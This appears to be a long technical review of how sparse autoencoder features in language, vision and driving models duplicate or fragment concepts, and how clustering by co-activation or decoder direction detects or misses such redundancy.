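Suppose rivers appear in 30% of texts about bridges and nowhere else, and the dictionary has room for only one of the two concepts. Both concepts have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A feature that adds only the bridge direction has an average squared error of 0.30 on bridge texts, because it misses the rivers. If it also adds 0.3 of the river direction, the error is 0.09 on the 70% of bridge texts without a river and 0.49 on the other 30%, which averages 0.21. The sparsity penalty rises by only about 4%.

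This happens only if the concepts are correlated. A concept unrelated to bridges would be equally common whether or not the bridge feature fired, so the decoder's fixed offset $b$ could account for its average. Rivers are more common in bridge texts than elsewhere, and only that excess is worth adding to the bridge feature.

Besides width, the number of features allowed to fire at once can cause such mixtures. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that allowing too few promotes mixtures of correlated concepts, while allowing too many leads to degenerate mixtures of another kind. An analyst therefore can't avoid the problem simply by choosing the sparsest SAE.

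### Sharding

Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for features that have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoder weights, and that fire in different contexts. In their hypothetical example, an SAE learns several colour features instead of one that fires whenever colour matters. Each fires only if an unrelated condition also holds, such as gendered language or a certain position in the sentence. An explanation of the model's behaviour would then wrongly include the context as part of the concept.

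Sharding does not affect the basic objective, because the penalty is the same whether one feature covers every context or two divide the contexts between them. The only drawback is that the extra feature takes up a place in the dictionary. Many training methods add a term to reduce the number of features that never fire, and Zhang and Wang suggest that this may favour sharding, since an unused feature can start firing in some of the contexts that a frequently used one covered.

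An SAE trained to minimize squared error can also use many features for a direction of little importance. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Disturbing that direction at tokens after the first had no appreciable effect on the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output used two features for the same direction.

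Correlation-based clustering makes a different error with each of the four patterns:

| Pattern | Co-activation | Decoder similarity | Error in clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Near zero between the parts | High if the shared component is strong (0.90 for algebra and geometry) | Puts the parts of one concept in separate groups |
| Absorption | Zero between the general and specific features, or weakened strengths if partial | Moderate to high (0.71 for bridges and Golden Gate) | Separates a specific concept from the general one |
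| Hedging | Nothing to compare, since one column holds both concepts | 0.96 between the mixture and the pure bridge direction | Treats two concepts as one |
| Sharding | Near zero | Close to 1 | Misses duplicates |

CORD could still pair split or sharded features, as long as no third feature fires with only one of them. No method that groups whole columns can help with hedging.

### Which duplicates survive training

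Zhang and Wang's argument about merging gives a general reason to expect co-activation measures to miss duplicates. If training removes features that activate similarly but keeps those that only add similar directions, most surviving duplicates should be ones that correlation can't detect.

However, how much merging two features lowers the sparsity penalty depends on their decoder directions. If the features always fire with equal strength, and their directions have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, merging them changes the penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2+2c}$ per unit of strength.

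| Decoder cosine | Penalty saved by merging | TopK slots saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sparsity penalty pushes hardest against pairs with perpendicular directions and doesn't push against exact duplicates, which fire alike and add the same vector. A TopK SAE does save a slot by merging exact duplicates, so the argument is sound for TopK training but has a gap for SAEs trained with a penalty.

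Zhang and Wang also measured how often similar features fire together. They took feature pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 from five families of SAEs, kept those in which each feature fired at least 20 times, and sorted them by how much their firing positions overlapped. For comparison, they took pairs with a cosine below 0.3 and similar firing counts from the same SAEs.

| Firing pattern | Definition | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
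|---|---|---|---|
| Almost together | At least 80% of each feature's firings are shared | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Nested | At least 80% of one feature's firings are shared, but at most 60% of the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Partial overlap | All other pairs | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Largely separate | Jaccard at most 0.1, and at most 20% of either feature's firings are shared | 21.5% | 80.0% |

These figures contradict the strong form of the prediction. Only about a fifth of the similar pairs fire at largely separate positions, and a larger share fire at nearly the same positions. Pairs with similar decoder directions are far more likely to fire together than the comparison pairs. Requiring at least 20 firings excludes the rarest features, so the true share of separate pairs may be somewhat higher.

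A weaker version of the prediction still holds. For rare features, phi is roughly the geometric mean of two shares, the fraction of each feature's firings that overlap with the other's. A threshold of 0.8 would find the pairs that almost always fire together, but it would miss every nested pair, every largely separate pair and many of the partial overlaps. Overall, it would miss more than half of the similar pairs, mostly because their firing overlaps only partly.

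These pairs may not all be duplicates. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, at which two directions share only half of their squared length. The bridge and Golden Gate features in the absorption example, with a cosine of 0.71, would count as a redundant pair. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even two directions with a cosine close to 1 can push a model's output in opposite ways if its later layers don't respond to the component the directions share.

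Firing apart is also weak evidence of sharding, since 80% of the comparison pairs do it. Zhang and Wang therefore ran a stricter search, which also required the two features' encoder weights to have a cosine similarity of at most 0.4. Only 2.6% to 3.8% of the redundant pairs passed, depending on how many features the SAE used per input, but more than half of the SAEs with fewer than 50 features firing at a time had at least one such pair.

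Zhang and Wang then asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read examples of text on which the features in the largely separate pairs fired. They did not tell it which pairs had similar directions. In 15.8% of the similar pairs and 3.3% of the comparison pairs, it twice identified the features as distinct subtypes of one broader category. In one SAE, for example, one feature fired on "they" and another on "he" and "she". The examples were insufficient to judge about half of the similar pairs, so 15.8% is a rough estimate at best.

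### Duplicates among the dominant features

Redundancy is concentrated in the features that matter most for reconstruction. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the total firing strength on an input, averaged over inputs. Across more than 600 SAEs, each with thousands of features, the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total strength.

They ranked each SAE's features by dominance and counted each feature's partners, meaning other features whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. Features in the top quarter averaged more partners than the average active feature in 71.5% of the SAEs, and 1.64 times as many in the median SAE. In SAEs of the standard design, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features had a partner within the top quarter.

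Redundant pairs in the top quarter also had less similar encoder weights than other redundant pairs, with an average cosine of 0.43 compared with 0.66. This suggests that dominant duplicates fire under more varied conditions and are harder to find by correlation, though Zhang and Wang point out that encoder weights are only indirect evidence of firing.

These results suggest checking the decoder directions of the dominant features first, because their clusters may be unreliable even though their correlations are the easiest to estimate.

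### The determiner pair

Zhang and Wang's main example of sharding is a pair of determiner features in Pythia-160M, one for "the" and one for possessives. Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the features fired together only seven times in 192 passages from Wikipedia articles. Both come from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, of which up to 80 fire on each token.

To compare the two features' effects in the same contexts, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 short prompts that stop just before a noun, such as "The committee's primary" and "His ultimate". They dropped two prompts on which one of the features already fired. On each of the remaining 18, they added one feature's direction to the activation at the last token, scaled to about 5% of the activation's typical length, and let the model continue the text. They then did the same with the other feature.

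The outcome was the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next word. The score rose on 15 of the 18 prompts with one feature and on 16 with the other. The effect cosine of 0.943 compares these two lists of 18 changes, so it measures how similarly the two features affect one word's score across prompts, not their effects on the model's whole vocabulary. Some of the similarity arises because two lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a fairly high cosine.

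The result is more convincing because Zhang and Wang compared the pair with two control features, which had the same firing counts and directions nearly perpendicular to those of the pair. On average, the determiner features raised the score for "aim" by 0.47 more than the controls did, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.60. However, they chose "aim" after exploring the features' effects, so the test does not show how similar the effects would be for a word chosen in advance.

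Splitting could also explain the pair. If each feature combined a shared determiner component with a perpendicular component of its own, a cosine of 0.74 would require the shared component to be about 1.7 times as strong as the separate one. "The" and the possessives differ grammatically, and the model may well use that difference. The experiment shows that the two directions have a common effect, but doesn't test what would be lost if one direction replaced the other everywhere.

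### Similar features that do fire together

Grandien and colleagues studied redundancy by starting instead with features that fire on the same inputs. They trained several types of SAE, most with 6,144 features, on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from images alone). They linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was active for at least 90% of the specific feature's firing, weighted by strength. Features linked to the same general feature are siblings.

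In one type of SAE, about 1,700 features for CLIP (about half of those in its hierarchy) and 700 for DINOv2 (about a third) had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. This suggests that training does not reliably merge features that fire alike.

However, this SAE had an unusual training objective. It had to reconstruct each image well using its 64 strongest features, and also using 128, 256 and so on, up to all 6,144. The largest settings put little or no limit on how many features fire, so they do little to encourage similar features to merge. In a plain TopK SAE for CLIP, the average overlap between siblings was only 0.024, compared with 0.320 in this one. The averages aren't fully comparable, because the plain SAE's sibling groups were about three times as large, and a large group's average can be low even if one pair overlaps heavily. Still, the difference fits Zhang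 and Wang's account, in which sparsity encourages features to merge.

A high overlap also doesn't make siblings duplicates. Each row of this table is a whole image, so two features count as firing together even when they respond to different objects in the same photograph. In one hierarchy, a chicken feature has roosters, hens and eggs beneath it, three distinct concepts that often appear in the same picture. Overlap with the closest sibling averaged 0.065 for the most general CLIP features and over 0.45 for those on the next three levels down, where the concepts are narrower and harder to tell apart.

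Grandien and colleagues call these features "potentially redundant" and say it is still difficult to automatically separate very similar features from truly redundant ones. Zhang and Wang's pairs have similar directions but may fire on different inputs, while the image siblings may have quite different directions even though they fire on similar inputs. The evidence that two features are duplicates is strong only if they have similar directions and also fire on similar inputs.

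### Composite features and changes to training

Decoder similarity can be hard to interpret because a feature's direction may combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of different sizes, also trained *meta-SAEs*, which take the decoder directions of one SAE as input and break them down into sparser parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into components for scientists, Germany and famous people. The splitting and absorption examples also produce directions that combine concepts. Features for two German physicists might therefore have a high cosine similarity because they share components, even though neither could replace the other.

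Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent these problems during training with Matryoshka SAEs, which contain a series of nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation alone. The smallest dictionary can't use specific features outside it to make up for gaps in its general ones, so absorption increases its reconstruction error. But a small dictionary is narrow, so training again favors hedging. This may partly explain why Grandien and colleagues found that this design learned mostly abstract image features without a clear order from general to specific.

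Jin and colleagues add a consistency penalty instead. For each feature, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction and penalise

$$\cos^2(d_j,d_k)\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i h_{ij}^2}+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i h_{ik}^2}\right),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on input $i$ and the sums run over a batch of inputs. The penalty is zero if the cosine is negative. Taking the square root after summing over inputs reverses the usual preference. For 1,000 texts about bridges, of which 100 mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the bracket is 41.6 with separate features and 44.1 with absorption. It also penalises sharding. One feature covering all 1,000 texts contributes 31.6, while two that each cover half contribute 44.7.

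The guarantee depends on the general feature's own inputs having enough total strength. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held in 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in SAEs with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. Their method reduced splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but reconstructed less accurately. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may also suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar.

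Less absorption should help correlation-based clustering, because general and specific features would fire together again, but it can also make duplicates harder to identify. In Grandien and colleagues' comparison, the image SAE with nested sparsity levels had the deepest hierarchies, and many of its sibling features overlapped.

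## Groups found in real models

Researchers used clustering to find redundant neurons in language models before SAEs became common. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), they grouped neurons with correlated activations in the language models BERT and XLNet, kept one neuron from each group at random and discarded the rest. They then measured how well the remaining neurons supported a range of language tasks. At one clustering threshold, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy.

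Keeping a random neuron makes this a demanding test, because accuracy should fall if the discarded neurons carried information that the one kept lacked. But the test measures redundancy only for those tasks, so a neuron that none of them needs would also count as removable.

Raw neurons suit this method better than SAE features do. A neuron in these models has a non-zero value on almost every token, so nearly all tokens help estimate its correlations. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens, and its phi with a much more common feature can't be high. SAE training also penalises many pairs that fire together, whereas ordinary language-model training doesn't directly penalise two neurons for carrying the same signal. Much of the duplication left in an SAE is therefore hard to see in correlations. In BERT and XLNet, some of the redundancy was between neighbouring layers, which an SAE trained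 on a single layer can't show.

The purpose differs too. An analyst who only wants to discard neurons can drop one that responds to the same mixture of concepts as another, without knowing what the group means. People usually cluster SAE features to interpret the groups, and an interpretation is harder to check than accuracy on a task.

### Features that fire in the same text

Li and colleagues looked for large groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features from the model's twelfth layer. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model. For each pair of features, they counted the 256-token blocks in which both had a value above 1. From these counts they calculated phi and four other similarity measures, then applied *spectral clustering*. This method builds a matrix from the similarities, uses its leading eigenvectors to give each feature a position, and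 runs k-means on the positions. This tends to keep similar features in the same group.

When Li and colleagues clustered the features into two groups, one contained features that fired mainly on code and mathematics, and the other contained features that fired on English prose. With three groups, the prose features split into those for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and those for long scientific papers. To label the groups, the researchers recorded which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block of text from 10,000 documents, then compared this with the part of the Pile that each document came from.

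To check whether features in the same group had similar decoder directions, they clustered the features again by decoder cosine and measured the chance-corrected agreement between the two groupings. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. Of the five measures, phi gave the best match on both tests. The agreement between groupings was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy on random directions.

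These figures show that the link is not due to chance, but it could still be weak, because with 16,000 features even a weak association can be many standard deviations from zero. The groups are also far too large to be single concepts. A feature for semicolons in code and one for integrals could share a group because both fire in technical documents, although they would rarely fire on the same token.

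*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes much smaller groups, which the researchers call feature families. They trained SAEs on embeddings (single vectors, each summarising a whole text) of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They kept only features whose labels predicted their firing well, and linked two features when the conditional probability of co-activation was above 0.1. They then reduced the links to a maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of links with the greatest total weight. They pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, which gave families with a general "parent" and more specific "children". When they removed the parents and repeated the procedure, they found more families inside or overlapping the first ones.

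The median family had between five and seven features. In the astrophysics SAEs, children fired with their parent roughly 7 to 12 times as often as with each other, as one would expect of a general concept with separate subtypes. In the computer science SAEs, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. It was lowest in the largest SAE, where children fired with each other nearly as often as with their parent. Those families could equally be sets of topics that tend to appear in the same papers.

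Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* describes clusters of co-occurring features in GPT-2 Small. The features in one cluster seem to map a token's position in a web address. In other clusters, features combine to express something or resolve an ambiguity. Most features could still be interpreted individually, so they don't appear to be duplicates.

In a comment on the online post *Broken Latents*, Clarke describes a group that has child features for the days of the week and a parent feature that indicates whether the token begins with a space. On a token such as "Monday" with a leading space, the Monday feature and the parent both fire, each at roughly half strength. Correlation would group these features because they fire on the same tokens, even though a weekday and a leading space are different concepts.

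Clarke also found that clusters were smaller and less common in wider SAEs, and suggests that co-occurrence happens mainly in small SAEs with coarse features. A wider SAE might, for example, have room for a single feature for "Monday" with a leading space.

Greater width by itself also makes a typical pair of features fire together less often. In the smallest GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues trained, about one in 500 of all possible pairs fire together on an average token. In their largest, about one in five million do. The same amount of text therefore contains far fewer joint firings for detecting any given link. Splitting and absorption also make features fire together less often, while leaving a concept spread over several of them. So fewer clusters in a wide SAE don't mean that its features have become independent concepts.

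### Four driving modes

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports the most detailed example of clustering by firing. The model it studies plans a car's path for the next five seconds. It receives an image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a *route intent*, an instruction to go straight, turn left or turn right. Past motion and route intent set the starting value of a single vector. Four transformer blocks then update the vector with information from the image, and the model uses the result to propose 50 paths and choose one.

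The researchers trained an SAE on the final value of this vector, with 384 features, of which at most 24 fire on any scene. Removing very rare and very common features left 258. They linked pairs of features with a phi of at least 0.35 and treated each connected component of three or more features as a cluster. This gave four clusters containing 161 features in total and left 97 unclustered.

To interpret each cluster, they summed the activations of its features and looked at the 50 scenes with the highest totals. Within each cluster, all 50 scenes had the same route intent. The speed and braking figures below are in standard deviations from the average over all scenes.

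| Features | Route intent | Speed | Braking | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Straight | −1.04 | −0.52 | Slow or stopped, going straight |
| 36 | Left | −1.07 | +2.00 | Slow left turn |
| 34 | Straight | +0.98 | −0.30 | Fast, going straight |
| 27 | Right | −1.04 | +1.12 | Slow right turn |

For a broader test, they assigned each scene to the cluster with the highest average activation, and labeled each cluster with the most common route intent among its scenes. The labels matched the route intent of 98.3% of scenes overall, with 99.8% for going straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These rates imply that 78% to 89% of scenes had a straight intent, so always guessing "straight" would have been correct that often. The average of the three rates, which weights each intent equally, is 93.0%, compared with 33.3% for always guessing "straight".

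The result depends on the threshold, but the four groups are not an accident of one setting. At 0.20, chains of weak links joined 238 of the 258 features into one component, which hid the groups. At 0.40, there were six clusters, with 43, 29, 27, 23, 3 and 3 features. The four largest were smaller versions of the original clusters, with the same route intents. Clustering by modularity, which needs no threshold, gave 94.3% of features the same label as the original clustering.

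The limit on phi also affects which features can be linked. The most common of the 258 features fires on 46.5% of scenes. At a threshold of 0.35, it can link directly only to features that fire on at least 9.6% of scenes, however closely a rarer feature depends on it. Clustering might therefore leave a specific feature, such as one for a particular hazard, out of the driving mode it belongs to.

### Recovering an input

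The model receives route intent as one of three input settings, so the 98.3% accuracy doesn't show that it inferred the intent from the road. This setting also helps initialise the vector that the SAE takes as input. Speed, which separates the two straight clusters, is also available from the past motion. The features in a cluster might correlate simply because the same input activates them all.

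The researchers tested whether the features merely copy these inputs. They took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route intents and two artificial motion histories, one for a stopped car and the other for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in the features among the inputs and their interactions. An interaction is an effect of one input that depends on another, such as a response to a left-turn instruction that differs between images.

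| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route intent and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and route intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The terms that involve the image add up to 32.8%, so the features don't simply copy the other inputs, but the terms without the image add up to 67.0%. The analysis combines all the features instead of treating each cluster separately. Features that closely follow route intent should correlate strongly with each other, so the clusters may depend on route intent more than the average feature does. The shares also depend on the settings the researchers chose. For example, a wider range of speeds would probably have given past motion a larger share.

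A more direct check would be to repeat the clustering on scenes with the same route intent and similar speeds. Any remaining groups would have to reflect something else, such as road layout or traffic lights. The existing clusters show that the model's features are organised by driving mode, but not whether the 36 left-turn features duplicate each other. The clustering used only the features' firing, so those 36 could add quite different directions to the vector.

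### Groups of similar directions

The best-known groups found by clustering decoder directions are for days of the week and months of the year. In 2024, Engels and colleagues clustered SAE features by decoder cosine and rebuilt activations using only the features in one cluster. For days and months, the rebuilt activations lay around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) also shows rings for days and months in the language model Mistral-7B.

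A circle needs only two dimensions, but sparsity favors using many SAE features to represent it. Suppose a concept moves the activation around a circle of radius 1. Three features with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly if two can fire at once. At a point halfway between two of these directions, both features must have a value of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A single feature pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to 1. If only one feature can fire at a time, the SAE needs 32 of them to keep the error within 10% of the radius.

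Dalili and Mahdavi prove more general versions of both points. If a concept varies in $d$ dimensions and only $k$ features can fire for it, with $k<d$, the number of directions needed is at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the concept's strength, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. For a circle and one feature at a time, halving the error doubles this minimum. They also show that even when a set of perpendicular directions can already reconstruct the concept, adding another direction in the same subspace lowers the loss, provided the sparsity penalty is not too large.

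Each feature around a ring covers a different part of it, so the features are not duplicates. They aren't fully separate concepts either, since their order around the ring carries information. The group can be large. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features that responded to the names of months, and the 12 with the largest contributions accounted for only 28% of the total activation.

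### How many dimensions a cluster spans

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured how much redundancy decoder clusters contain. They clustered the decoder directions of two published SAEs, one with 24,576 features for GPT-2 and one with 65,536 for Mistral-7B. They used spectral clustering for GPT-2, while for Mistral-7B they linked directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 and took the connected components as clusters. For each cluster of more than three features, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find how many dimensions were needed to capture at least 80% of the variance among the directions. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B.

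A typical ten-feature cluster would therefore need about six dimensions in Mistral-7B and between four and five in GPT-2. The ratio doesn't measure what share of the features are duplicates. PCA normally begins by subtracting the features' average, which removes any direction they all share. The table below shows the ratio for some idealised clusters, with and without this step.

| Cluster | Ratio with average subtracted | Ratio without subtraction |
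|---|---|---|
| Ten perpendicular directions | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ten directions, every cosine 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Ten near-copies, every cosine 0.95 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Twelve directions evenly spaced around a circle | 6 | 6 |

With the average subtracted, ten near-copies get the same ratio as ten unrelated directions, because only the small differences between the copies remain, and these spread over nine dimensions. For clusters of other sizes, unrelated directions have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because PCA needs to capture only 80% of the variance. The medians should therefore be compared with a value in this range, not with 1. The median clusters are somewhat more compact than unrelated directions would be, but much less compact than a ring.

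Without subtraction, the ratio would reveal near-copies, and medians of 1.67 and 2.18 would be much too low for typical clusters to consist of near-copies. Neither version of the ratio supports the claim that half of the features are dispensable. The high ratio for the circle doesn't support it either, because twelve features around a circle can represent twelve different months. The difference between Mistral-7B and GPT-2 is hard to interpret because the clustering methods differed.

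Dalili and Mahdavi take the clusters as a reason to learn groups during training. Their SAE for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions each. Its sparsity limit applies to whole groups, with 20 active on each token. They tested it on ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and colours. For each family, they selected the group that best detected its members, then used the group's six values to predict which member was present. The predictions were right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for predictions from up to six features of the best standard SAE. The gap is partly due to the six-feature limit, since an SAE with a separate feature for each month can't cover all twelve with six. With a limit of 24 values, the figures were 94.8% and 86.7%.

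This test is useful because it checks whether a group still distinguishes its members. A single variable for "weekday" would show that the members share a concept but lose the information about which day it is. However, the grouped SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than the standard SAEs.

### Many features without a cluster

Spectral clustering puts every feature in a group, even one with no close neighbours. HDBSCAN, another common algorithm, groups only the features in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. In one informal experiment, a team ran HDBSCAN on the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It labelled more than 90% of features as noise in every layer of Gemma. In GPT-2, the layer with the highest share of clustered features had about 35% in clusters.

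Some of the clusters it found were easy to recognise. One contained 17 features for compass directions, with separate features for words such as "northern" and "southern". Another contained features for the days of the week and one for "yesterday". A third contained five features for different uses of the word "side". An SAE feature labelled as noise can still have a clear meaning but no close neighbours in decoder direction, and forcing it into a group would be misleading.

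Decoder cosine can also miss features that belong together, because two directions in the same plane may be perpendicular. *k-subspace clustering* deals with this by replacing the centres of k-means with subspaces, such as planes. It assigns each direction to the nearest subspace, recalculates the subspaces and repeats.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B to find groups that represent the model's uncertainty between several states. If a text could be in any of three states, for example, their probabilities add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and points inside represent mixtures.

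Levinson divided the features into 512 and then 768 clusters, and selected 13 whose activations fitted a triangle or a similar shape with four corners. These had between 4 and 26 features each. For comparison, Levinson divided the features into random groups of the same sizes as the clusters, and only three of these groups passed the same selection.

Separate features might cover different parts of a triangle, so the shape alone does not show that the model represents a mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster. Five of the 13 real clusters passed near the corners or inside the triangle, including two that passed in both places. None of the three random groups passed. In the clearest case, near the corners, position explained an average of 61% of the variation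 in the probabilities, compared with 54% for the best feature.

However, the comparison with random groups is weak because there were only three. If five of the 16 clusters were going to pass regardless of how they were formed, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time. The position in a triangle is also two independent numbers calculated from the whole cluster, so it could do better than one feature just by combining several unrelated signals. Levinson raises this possibility for the clearest case, which has 26 features. Comparing the position with the best pair of features would be a stricter test.

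### What each route misses

Clustering features by firing and clustering them by direction find different kinds of groups. Features for individual weekdays rarely fire on the same token, so clustering by correlation across tokens separates them, while clustering by direction groups them because their directions are similar. The feature for a leading space fires with the weekday features, but there is no obvious reason for its direction to be similar to theirs, so correlation is more likely to group it with them.

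The choice of input can change the result too. If each row of the table is a document instead of a token, weekday features may fire together in timetables and diaries, but they may also correlate with features for clock times, meetings and place names. Decoder clustering avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which texts the analyst collects, although the SAE's training data still affect the directions. Its main weakness is that it doesn't use information about when features fire. Two features with similar directions could be copies that divide a concept's inputs between them, or they could represent distinct concepts, such as "north" and "south".

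Engels and colleagues started with clusters and found some with a clear circular shape, including those for days and months. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* started with groups of features that represent curved concepts and compared how well five similarity measures separated them. Decoder cosine did not recover these groups, while conditional co-activation and Ising couplings worked best. The two results are compatible because decoder cosine can reveal a few clear rings and still miss many other curved concepts. The later study also found a previously unknown group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

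Li and colleagues found agreement between the two routes on groups of thousands of features. The routes may not agree on groups of five or ten, where an analyst would look for duplicates. To find duplicates, it makes more sense to use one route to propose a group and the other to check it.

### Labels given afterwards

In most of these studies, the groups got their names only after clustering. A sensible name is weak evidence on its own, because people and language models can usually find something in common among a handful of examples.

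The self-driving study shows that a poor cluster can still have an accurate label. At a threshold of 0.20, almost all the features fell into one component, which the researchers considered too coarse to interpret. The 50 scenes that activated it most strongly all had a straight route intent, so it scored perfectly on the same check that the four better clusters passed. The check covers only the scenes that activate a cluster most strongly, and most scenes have a straight intent anyway.

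Levinson's results give further reason for caution. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the corners of each triangle in 20 separate rounds. The cluster with the most consistent labels, which described instructional, promotional and metadata text, failed the prediction test both near the corners and inside the triangle, while the cluster with the clearest predictive advantage had some of the least consistent labels. Label coherence was also a poor way to distinguish real clusters from random ones.

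A group's label may also not match the labels of its members. One of Levinson's clusters has six features, and its corners are labelled third person, first person and second person. The automatic labels of the features that dominate those corners are programming terms, charitable organisations and conversational phrases. At most one of these is obviously related to grammatical person. Either the group represents something that its members' labels miss, or the group's label is wrong.

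Labels are better evidence when they come from outside the model or are tested on new examples. Li and colleagues used the source of each document, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the features. In the study of scientific abstracts, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a description of each feature family and used it to predict which other abstracts would activate the family. A vague or mistaken description could fail this test. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.73 and 0.86.

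A description can predict when a group of features fires even if the group doesn't represent a single concept. For example, "black holes or dust grains" would score well for a group with one feature for black holes and one for dust grains. It would help to compare the descriptions' scores with those for random groups of the same size, especially if the features in the random groups were equally easy to label.

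A group's label describes only what its features have in common, so it can't show whether they are redundant. For example, "compass directions" accurately describes a group of 17 features that HDBSCAN found in GPT-2, but the feature for "northern" can't replace the one for "southern".

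## Separating a shared concept from mere co-occurrence

Features can form a tight, easily labelled group just because they appear in the same texts. Suppose 10% of the inputs in a table are about football. One feature responds to injuries and another to sums of money. Each fires on 20% of the football inputs and 0.2% of the others, and within each part of the table they fire independently. With 100,000 inputs, the average counts are:

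| | Inputs | Each feature fires | Both fire | Expected if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 180 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Whole table | 100,000 | 2,180 | 400 | 48 | 0.17 |

If we know whether a text is about football, neither feature helps to predict the other. Across the whole table, they have a phi of 0.17 because 92% of the texts in which one of them fires are about football, where the other is also common. The correlation isn't sampling error, so a larger sample would only estimate it more precisely.

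When a topic is the only link between two features, their phi is the product of each feature's correlation with the topic, here 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17. If two features each fired on half of the football inputs, their phi would be 0.45, which is above the 0.35 threshold that produced the self-driving clusters.

### Other sources of joint firing

Document genre has the same effect as topic, as the forum layout and the software feature showed, and prompt templates can have a stronger one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "They are … years old" with different numbers to study how it represents age. If a table mixed these prompts with others about the temperature outside, features that responded to one template's wording would all fire on the same rows.

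Features for distinct concepts can also co-occur because their words are adjacent. A model's activation at one token carries information about earlier tokens, so both features can fire on the same token. Counting co-occurrence over blocks of text increases the overlap, because it also includes features that fire on different tokens in the same block.

Finally, some features fire almost everywhere. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls features "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fires on 95% of all inputs will also fire on 95% of the inputs that activate any unrelated feature. The phi between the two is zero, but the conditional co-activation is 0.95, which looks like a strong link.

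### Comparing within topics

The most direct remedy is to calculate the similarity separately for each topic. This assumes that the analyst knows the relevant topics and can label them accurately, and even small labelling errors can distort the result. If a classifier finds 80% of the football texts with no false positives, the 20% it misses end up among the "other" texts. They make up only 2% of that group, but they produce a phi of 0.13 between the two features there.

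Suvorikova and colleagues provide a test of whether similarity changes between topics. They keep the SAEs fixed, calculate activation similarities separately for documents on each topic, and treat the document as the unit of sampling. They compare whole SAEs, but an analyst could apply the same method to a single pair of features.

Splitting the data can also reveal groups that pooling hides. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. One of the models, OLMoE, sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. With 2,000 texts pooled, the clusters barely agreed with labels for what the heads do (adjusted Rand index 0.006). When Xu split the texts into four sets by the experts they used, the index in one set was 0.191.

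The best of four results tends to be high by luck, so Xu also divided the texts into four at random, ten times. The best index averaged 0.085 across these random divisions and never exceeded 0.151. The division by experts therefore reflected a real pattern in the statistics, although removing the resulting group of heads didn't harm the model in the way Xu had predicted.

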